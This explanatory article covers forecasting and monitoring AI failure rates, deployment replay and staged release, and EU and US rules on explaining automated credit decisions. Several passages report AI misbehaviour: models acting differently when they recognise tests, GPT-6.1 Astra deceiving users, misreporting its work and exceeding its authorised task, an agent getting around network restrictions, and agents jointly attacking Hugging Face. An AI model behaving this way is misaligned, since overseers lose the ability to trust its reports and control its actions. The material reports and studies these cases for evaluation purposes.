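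All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the tests left out a kind of request that makes up 5% of the 10 million received each day, all 500,000 of those requests could fail daily without contradicting the test result. The tests must also be independent. If a team writes 100 test questions and paraphrases each one 100 times, it has 10,000 tests, but if the paraphrases of a question all pass or fail together, they count as only 100 tests and the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100. If the checker detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

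*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly multiplies a measured failure rate by the number of queries to estimate how many failures to expect. The paper describes this as a first-order approximation because it assumes independent queries and fixed conditions. It repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any answer where the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. A buyer who receives a failure rate should ask which definition the supplier used.

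### Estimating failures too rare to see

Plain sampling is impractical for very rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. At a rate of 1 in a billion, a team would need about 10 billion samples to see ten failures.

*Importance sampling* deliberately makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. Researchers adjust the sampling so that this happens once in 10 attempts, and count each harmful beginning as a ten-thousandth of a failure. A thousand attempts then produce about 100 harmful beginnings, which count as 0.01 failures per 1,000 attempts, or 1 in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested the method on a benchmark of harmful requests. For most requests,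 1,000 adjusted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. That comparison can't confirm the method for rates far below 1 in 10,000, because the ordinary samples would contain no failures.

Adjusting the sampling usually requires extra training. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this by sampling only from the original model. They pause the model partway through its answers, use its internal activations to judge which unfinished answers seem most likely to end in the failure, and draw more of the remaining samples from those. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with plain sampling.

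Neither method helps a company find out which requests its users will send. A model might consistently fail on a particular request that makes up only one in a million.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast how bad the worst request will be. A model that refuses a request today might comply on the 500th attempt, so they consider each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response to it shows the behaviour in question. Researchers can measure this probability even when no test has failed.

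In an invented example, a company tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −9.21 and −6.91, and the second is 0.75 times the first. The forecast assumes the same ratio holds for every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | |
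|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 5.4% | Forecast |

The real method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which turns the constant ratio into a straight line. It then fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, gives a reason to expect a straight line, but only under certain conditions.

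Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the figure was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests the misses were large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

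They also forecast whether any of up to 90,000 instruction prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one.

A language model wrote the queries in the misuse experiment, so they were probably more alike than real requests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot, and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

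They attribute this to real prompts being a mixture of kinds. If one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that makes the model fail, a million test prompts will probably include none of that kind, while 10 billion prompts in use will include about 100. The line fitted to the test prompts then doesn't account for the prompts that cause failures. This can happen even when test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so making the tests more realistic doesn't solve the problem.

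No forecaster can extract information that the test set doesn't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, training it so that the scores of its riskiest inputs do fall along the line. In two settings built for the purpose, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that hardly altered the model reduced the error by a factor of about three. A bank that buys its model from a supplier can't train the model this way itself, but it could ask whether the supplier's forecasts have been accurate on real users' prompts.

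### Predicting success on a new task

The bank may have the more ordinary worry that the model can't do the job. An average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) doesn't help much with this, because a model that gets 80% on a mathematics benchmark might fail any particular question in it.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks and models on the same 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features that make a task harder without requiring more ability, such as length. A language model uses written rubrics to rate a task's demand on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way and gave them to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half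 the time.

In an illustration with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The forecast is that the model will fail, because its second ability (2) is below the task's demand (4). This is one of the few cases in which the same numbers can be used both to predict a result and to explain it.

Zhou and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to predict success from the demands. They scored the forecasts by *AUROC*, the probability that a question the model got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Random forecasts would score 0.5. The trees scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks they had never seen, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A large language model fine-tuned to make the same forecasts did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers attributed the lower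 score on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in their collection of tasks.

Nature has since published the research. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of it, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will answer a question correctly. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success for it would have been 71% accurate, which makes the 88% less impressive than it sounds.

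These forecasts predict ability, and the collection includes few tasks in which a model acts over many steps. The bank's agent was able to leave the application open, so a profile of its abilities would not have predicted the withdrawal.

### Replaying real use before release

If tests should resemble use, an obvious approach is to make them out of it. OpenAI does this by replaying old conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

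1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, and use it to count how often each occurs. These counts are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare.

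The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had updated the software after GPT-5.4 came out, so the figures are not exactly those OpenAI would have had on release day.

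OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 of the same 13.

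A forecasting method should also be more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, replay wasn't clearly more accurate. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, and its average was no better on the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed a lot and only 3 of the other 9, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

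The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to separate errors in the simulation from changes in what users asked. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. Without them, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

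Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict, so OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools. When this model had only the conversation, a judge comparing simulated and real episodes mistook the simulated episode for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the model also had the original episode, the code files, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to networks, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

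A company without OpenAI's records can use public conversations. When the researchers used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The bank would do better to replay its own customers' conversations, if its privacy terms allow this.

Replaying conversations doesn't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI says the method's lower limit is about 1 failure in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

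### Models that recognise a test

A test that finds no bad behaviour is also less reassuring if the model behaved well because it noticed it was being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Experiments that changed this reasoning showed that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

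Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are. They showed complete conversations with GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real or a test. They also counted how often GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to how people were checking or scoring it.

| Conversations | Labelled a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
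| Replayed real use | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for deceptive scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on a task | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 29% |

A model that can spot a test when asked may not behave differently in one, and the copy relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. But if a model does behave differently, it could severely weaken a failure bound. If a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 100 of 10,000 clean tests are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000.

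### Changes after the forecast

A forecast that is right about the model can still fail if the way people use the model changes. Suppose the bank's agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, and in 1 of every 100 when a customer wants to change a locked record. If 1% of conversations involve a locked record, the overall rate is about 2 in 10,000. If the price-comparison website then brings in customers who change their minds more often, and that share rises to 5%, the overall rate rises to about 6 in 10,000.

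A bank that knows the rate for each kind of conversation can recalculate when the mix shifts:

overall rate = Σ wₖ rₖ

where wₖ is the share of conversations of kind k and rₖ is the failure rate for that kind. This is a good reason to record failures by kind, although it can't help with a kind of conversation that has never occurred before.

The model's behaviour can also change when the supplier releases an update or the bank edits its own standing instructions. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the instructions during that time. The bank should therefore fix the model version in its contract if it can, and rerun its tests after any change to the prompt, the tools or the model.

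The failure rate per message is a poor guide to the risk from users who want the model to fail, because they will keep trying. If a request has a 1% chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who sends it 500 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Jones and colleagues studied only people who don't adjust their requests in response to the model, and acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust theirs.

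Forecasts can't assume that agents act independently if the agents communicate. If 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of joining an attack and decide separately, about one would be expected to join, and ten would be very unlikely. If one agent's message can persuade the rest, there may usually be none but occasionally several hundred, as happened when about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. Testing agents one at a time can't reveal this, so they have to be tested together.

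### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. It had planned to release the model in October, as part of ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and to have it do complex work with less human help. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in the tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on those points.

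Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A more persistent agent may also be less likely to stop when it reaches a locked record.

Press reports don't include failure rates. Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the report didn't identify the evaluations. So outsiders can't judge how large the difference was or whether the tests resembled ordinary use. No one will learn whether the forecast was right either, because the model never went into service. The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its tests, but weak evidence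 about how accurate those tests are.

A worse test result doesn't always stop a release. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. Somebody has to decide how bad a result must be to stop a release, preferably before seeing the result.

### Releasing in stages

Real use is the only test set that certainly resembles real use, so a cautious company starts with a small share of it. For a service with 10 million uses a day, one day without a failure at each stage gives these limits:

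| Share of traffic | Uses in a day | 95% upper limit | Failures a day within that limit at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 10% | 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |

The company should choose the first users at random, because volunteers tend to be more experienced and more forgiving. It should also wait long enough for failures to show up, since a customer may not notice for a month that the agent withdrew her application. And it needs to have the old version ready so it can switch back.

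Detecting a problem helps only if someone then stops it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but according to Mint, the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. A service with 10 million uses a day handles about a million in two and a half hours.

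### Watching the inputs and the outcomes

After release, the quickest thing to monitor is *input drift*, a change in what the system receives. Lenders often use the population stability index, which sorts applicants into groups and compares each group's share then and now:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the share of the bank's applicants with short address histories rises from 20% to 35%, the index is about 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 deserves attention and anything above 0.25 is a major shift. The index can give a warning within days because it is calculated without checking whether the decisions were right. For the same reason, it can't show whether they have become worse.

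Only outcomes can show that, and they arrive late. A borrower may take a year to default, and the bank never learns what would have happened to the people it refused. It can look at earlier signs, such as a first missed payment. It can also have staff read a random sample of the agent's conversations every week. If they read 300 and find no unrequested withdrawals, the upper limit on the rate of such withdrawals for that week is 1%. They should also read complaints but leave them out of the estimate, because customers who complain aren't a random sample.

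Jones and colleagues also suggest monitoring near misses. The highest elicitation probability among recent requests shows how close a model is to a failure. The company can also refit its forecast line as real requests come in.

### Attribution drift

SageMaker Clarify, the Amazon service that no longer accepts new customers, can also monitor whether the model's reasons have changed. It compares the ranking of features by their overall attributions in the training data with their ranking in live data. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives an invented example about college admissions:

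| Feature | Attribution in training data | Attribution in live data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score (an admissions test) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The measure is called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It takes the features in their live order, divides each one's training attribution by log₂(position + 1), and adds up the results. Here the live order is class rank, grades, SAT score:

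0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.716

The same sum in the training order is 1.041. Dividing the first sum by this one gives 0.69, where a perfect match would give 1. Clarify raises an alert if the result is below 0.90.

An alert means that the order of importance differs between the two sets of data. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model has changed or become less accurate or fair, since the same model can produce different attributions for different applicants. If a college started to receive applications from students with nearly identical test scores, the SAT's attribution would shrink, but the model might still be working correctly. AWS says only that such a drift warrants a closer look.

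The absence of an alert shows even less. In the example, 0.69 is the lowest possible score, because the order has completely reversed. If only the SAT score and grades had swapped places, the score would be 0.93 and there would be no alert, even though the most important feature had changed. The live attributions affect the score only through their order. If they became 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 in the original order, the NDCG would still be 1, the maximum, even though the SAT score no longer stood out.

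Attributions also can't reveal a change in the world that doesn't affect applicants' data. If interest rates rise and people with debts at 40% of their income start to default more often, the bank's inputs, scores and attributions may all stay the same, and the bank would find out from missed payments instead.

### Whether prediction is impossible in principle

Some writers think forecasting advanced AI will fail however good the methods become. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the best-known case. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2020), he argues that people can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. If a person could predict every decision of such a system, he reasons, they could make the same decisions and would then be as intelligent as the system, which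 contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent.

His companion paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2020), argues that for some decisions of an advanced system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. A complete explanation would be as complicated as the system and might be too complicated for any human to understand, while a simpler one would leave something out.

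The argument about prediction is plausible for exact moves, but it doesn't rule out predicting other things about a system's behaviour. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win, as Yampolskiy accepts. The player can also predict that the program will never move a rook diagonally, because the game software rejects illegal moves. Likewise, if the bank removes the agent's permission to withdraw applications, it can predict that the agent won't withdraw one, however clever the agent is.

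That prediction depends on the permission system having no flaw the agent could find. OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them, and a more capable system would presumably find more flaws. So the argument does apply to controls that people have checked only for weaknesses they could think of. A bank can reduce this risk by giving the agent access to fewer systems, which leaves less to check.

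People also appeal to Rice's theorem, a 1950s computer science result that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem doesn't rule out deciding this for a particular program. For example, anyone can check all the possible results of a simple loan scorecard in a few minutes.

In principle, a team could also check a language model case by case if the model reads and writes a limited amount of text. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 2,000 tokens, which is too many to check. The team could still establish a statistical bound, which depends on the number of tests and how the team chose them, not on how many prompts exist.

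Few people need the complete account of a model that the argument about explanation requires. The applicant who asked whether paying off debt would get her the loan wanted only that answer, and the bank could give it exactly by running the model 50 times. An explanation can be both accurate and comprehensible if the question is narrow enough, though people might not know which narrow questions to ask about a system far beyond human ability.

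Yampolskiy's arguments are much harder to answer when the concern is a single catastrophic act by a system that can recognise tests. A bound from testing relies on the system behaving in use as it did in the tests, and a capable enough system could behave differently. No number of clean tests would then be reassuring. If a failure must not happen even once, the bank should remove the agent's ability to cause it, and use forecasts only for failures it can tolerate.

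## What the law requires and what a provider can promise

In the EU and the US, a bank that refuses someone a loan generally has to explain why. EU data protection law entitles people to know how a company reached an automated decision about them, and US credit law entitles them to the main reasons for a refusal. The EU's AI Act will also require suppliers to tell their business customers how accurate they can expect a system to be in use, which is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a forecast.

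### EU data protection law

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance of the processing and its likely consequences.

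These rules still apply when a lender buys its credit scores from another company. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the 2023 SCHUFA judgment. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in that case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The company that calculated the score may then have to provide the explanation.

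### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman, known as CK, who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain to CK the logic behind her credit score. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. The score it had sent her indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. In October 2019, a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company still provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision,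 concluded that the company had already done enough.

CK challenged the city's decision, and an Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert said this included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

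The CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't comply just by sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation. The company must provide an explanation even if the calculation is complex. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

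That suggestion favours the what-if question, but it isn't a requirement, and the CJEU left the Austrian court to decide the dispute. The words "actually applied" may have more effect, because they appear to rule out a letter like the one our loan applicant received, which gave missed payments as the reason when they had little to do with her score. An attribution computed from a surrogate model would also be doubtful if the surrogate and the real model gave different results for her.

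CK did not get everything on the expert's list. The CJEU said she could check her personal data through the general right of access, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the score it had sent her and the one that led to the refusal. It did not say that she must receive enough information to reproduce the calculation, so a person in her position may get an explanation and still be unable to tell whether it is true.

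The CJEU ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion.

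### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has its own rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 covers what the *provider* (the supplier) must tell the *deployer* (in our example, the bank). According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the system must be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output, and must come with instructions. These must state the system's intended purpose, its limitations, the accuracy the bank can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

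The provider has to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The duty to state the expected accuracy has no such qualification. So a provider that states the expected accuracy could apparently comply without offering any attributions.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision has the right to obtain from the bank "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer considered the score and then decided. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR mostly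 covers fully automated refusals.

The article doesn't say how detailed the explanation must be. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. This reading is sensible because it matches the purpose the CJEU found in the GDPR, but no ruling has yet confirmed it.

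In July 2026, the EU postponed some of these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement arrangements.

| Rule | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
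| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Article 86 still applies from its original date because it isn't among the exceptions in Article 113, which sets the timetable. However, the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

Under the amended Act, the operator of a high-risk system that was already in use before the relevant date has to comply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, this exemption covers Article 86, so a bank that keeps its present model might owe no explanation under the Act for years. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The GDPR has no such exemption, and for now it is more useful than the Act to a refused applicant.

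### US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they used a model. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, sets out the details. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. It can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

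The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several requirements that affect a lender using a model:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and must include every principal one, even if its connection with repayment isn't obvious.
- If the applicant failed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If an automatic rule rejected them, the lender must disclose the factor that triggered it.
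- Passing on the key factors behind a credit bureau's score is not enough.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary requires strict accuracy but little detail. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. A letter can therefore comply with the rule and still leave the applicant unsure what to change.

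Lenders can also use a sample form with a list of reasons. According to a copy of the regulation's appendix on CustomsMobile, proper use of the form satisfies the duty to state reasons. But if the bank's model used postcode and the bank ticked a box for income, the letter would misstate the factors in the score.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) told lenders to give specific reasons even if their decisions rely on complex algorithms, according to the summary in Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022). The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one about the sample forms, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The withdrawal didn't change the regulation or the commentary, neither of which has an exception for models that are hard to explain, though it may mean that the regulator now gives the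 subject less priority.

### Turning an attribution into reasons

The US commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below a baseline, which is the average score of either all applicants or those who only just passed.

On a scorecard that adds up points, the difference between the applicant's points for a factor and the average equals the factor's Shapley value for that baseline, apart from the sign. If a model's features interact, a lender could use SHAP in the same way, but it should check that the results are similar enough to satisfy the rule.

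Here are both comparisons for our applicant, whose estimated risk is 26%. All the figures are invented, including the new ones in the last column.

| Feature | Compared with all past applicants (average 8%) | Compared with people who only just got a loan (average 18%) |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | +12 | +2 |
| Debt as a share of income | +5 | +5 |
| Missed payments | +2 | +2 |
| Years at current address | 0 | 0 |
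| Income | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +18 | +8 |

Most people who narrowly qualified for a loan also live in postcodes the model scores as risky, so postcode explains little of the gap between them and her. The bank could therefore put either postcode or debt first, depending on which comparison it uses. Suppose it uses the first comparison and writes, "The principal reasons were your postcode, your debt as a share of income, and missed payments."

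Each reason is accurate, but the applicant will probably conclude that she should pay off some debt and keep up with her bills. The bank can run its model on altered copies of her file to find out whether those steps would change the decision.

| Change to her file | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | Refused |
| No missed payments | 25% | Refused |
| Debts cut from 50% to 45% of income | 27% | Refused |
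| Debts cut to 40% of income or less | 21% | Refused |
| Debts cut to 40% or less, and no missed payments | 19% | Approved |
| A postcode across the river | 13% | Approved |

Neither change she is likely to make would get her the loan by itself, but both together would. Separately, they lower her score by 5 points and 1 point, but together they lower it by 7, so the bank couldn't have worked out the combined effect by adding the separate ones.

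These results describe an application made today, but her next one will be later. By October 2027 her missed payments will be more than two years old, and the model will stop counting them. The bank updates her file to that date and adds a year at her address. It then runs the model 861 times, pairing every whole percentage of debt from 0 to 40 with every income from 10% below hers to 10% above, in steps of 1%. All the files with at least her present income score below 20%, but some with a lower income score 20% or more.

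It can now write a better letter:

> Our model estimated a 26% chance that you would not repay this loan. We lend when the estimate is below 20%. Compared with all our past applicants, your postcode raised your estimate most, followed by your debts (50% of your income) and two missed payments in the past two years. Neither reducing your debts nor having no missed payments would have been enough by itself, and reducing your debts only to 45% of your income would have raised your estimate slightly. You would have got the loan with debts at 40% of your income or less and no missed payments. You would also have got it with your actual details but a postcode across the river. Your missed payments will stop counting in October 2027. If you apply then with debts at 40% of your income or less, no new missed payments, the same address and at least your present income, the model we use today would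 put you below 20%. We may change the model before then, but you can ask us to check again before you rely on this. If any of this information is wrong, you can tell us and we will run your application again. You can also ask a member of staff to review the decision.

The bank would still have to add whatever the local law requires, such as the name of the supervising agency in the United States.

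The sentence about reducing her debts to 45% is awkward for the bank because a model that penalises someone for paying off debt is hard to defend. Having to write such sentences is useful because it may persuade the bank to retrain the model so that more debt can never lower the risk score.

### When the company chooses its own explanation

The bank's interests differ from the applicant's. It may prefer not to mention postcode, because doing so could lead to a discrimination complaint. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this kind of conflict is normal when people ask for explanations. After-the-fact explanations are ambiguous enough for a company to choose one that suits it. The researchers conclude that such explanations can't deliver the transparency the law is meant to achieve.

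The bank could easily do this through its choice of baseline. If it compares our applicant only with past applicants from her own postcode, postcode scores exactly zero, and debt and missed payments will probably top the list. The letter would then omit the feature with the largest effect on her result, even though every figure in it would be correct.

Disclosure rules can reduce this freedom. The US commentary allows other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of its two comparisons, and a bank would find it hard to defend an own-postcode baseline on that test. But the bank could still choose between two baselines that give different top reasons. A stricter rule could require a lender to choose one method and baseline in advance, use them for every applicant, and name them in each letter.

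Outside tests can reduce it further. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data protection authorities can obtain all the information they need from a company. An examiner could proceed as follows:

1. Run the bank's model on past applications and check that it reproduces the decisions in the bank's records. This guards against the kind of mismatch that CK found between the score she saw and the refusal she received.
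2. Draw 500 refusal letters at random.
3. Make the changes described in each letter and run the model again.
4. Count how many results differ from what the letter told the applicant.

If none of them differ, the examiner can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.6% of the bank's letters are wrong in this way. But a letter that mentioned debt and left out postcode would also pass, because everything in it would be true. The rules would have to specify which results a letter must include, such as the effect of changing each of the model's features alone.

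Bordt and colleagues seem right about an applicant who has only the letter. Their objection is much weaker if the bank knows that an independent examiner may run the model and compare the results with the bank's explanations. The examiner hardly needs those explanations, but the applicant does, and the examination gives her a reason to believe them.

### Promising that a model ignores an attribute

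A lender may want to promise that its model doesn't use ethnicity. It can easily check the literal claim by looking at the list of inputs. If ethnicity is an input, the lender can change it in many files while keeping everything else the same. If the output changes for even one file, the claim is false.

Even if the claim is true, the result may still be associated with ethnicity. Suppose 60% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live in postcodes that add 12 points to the risk score, and other postcodes add nothing. Postcode raises the first group's average score by 7.2 points and the second's by 2.4, although the model never receives anyone's ethnicity. The bank has to compare outcomes between groups and test how well its other inputs predict group membership to find such effects.

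The promise is riskier for a language model that takes applications by chat, because the model may pick up signs of nationality from a customer's name or phrasing even if the application has no field for it. The bank would have to test the model on conversations that differ only in those details.

A US rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed all references to the *effects test* from Regulation B, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Under that test, a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its results. It isn't clear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's interpretation. Lenders may now face less legal pressure to look for these effects, but they still need the same evidence to tell customers that ethnicity makes no difference.

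### What a provider can promise

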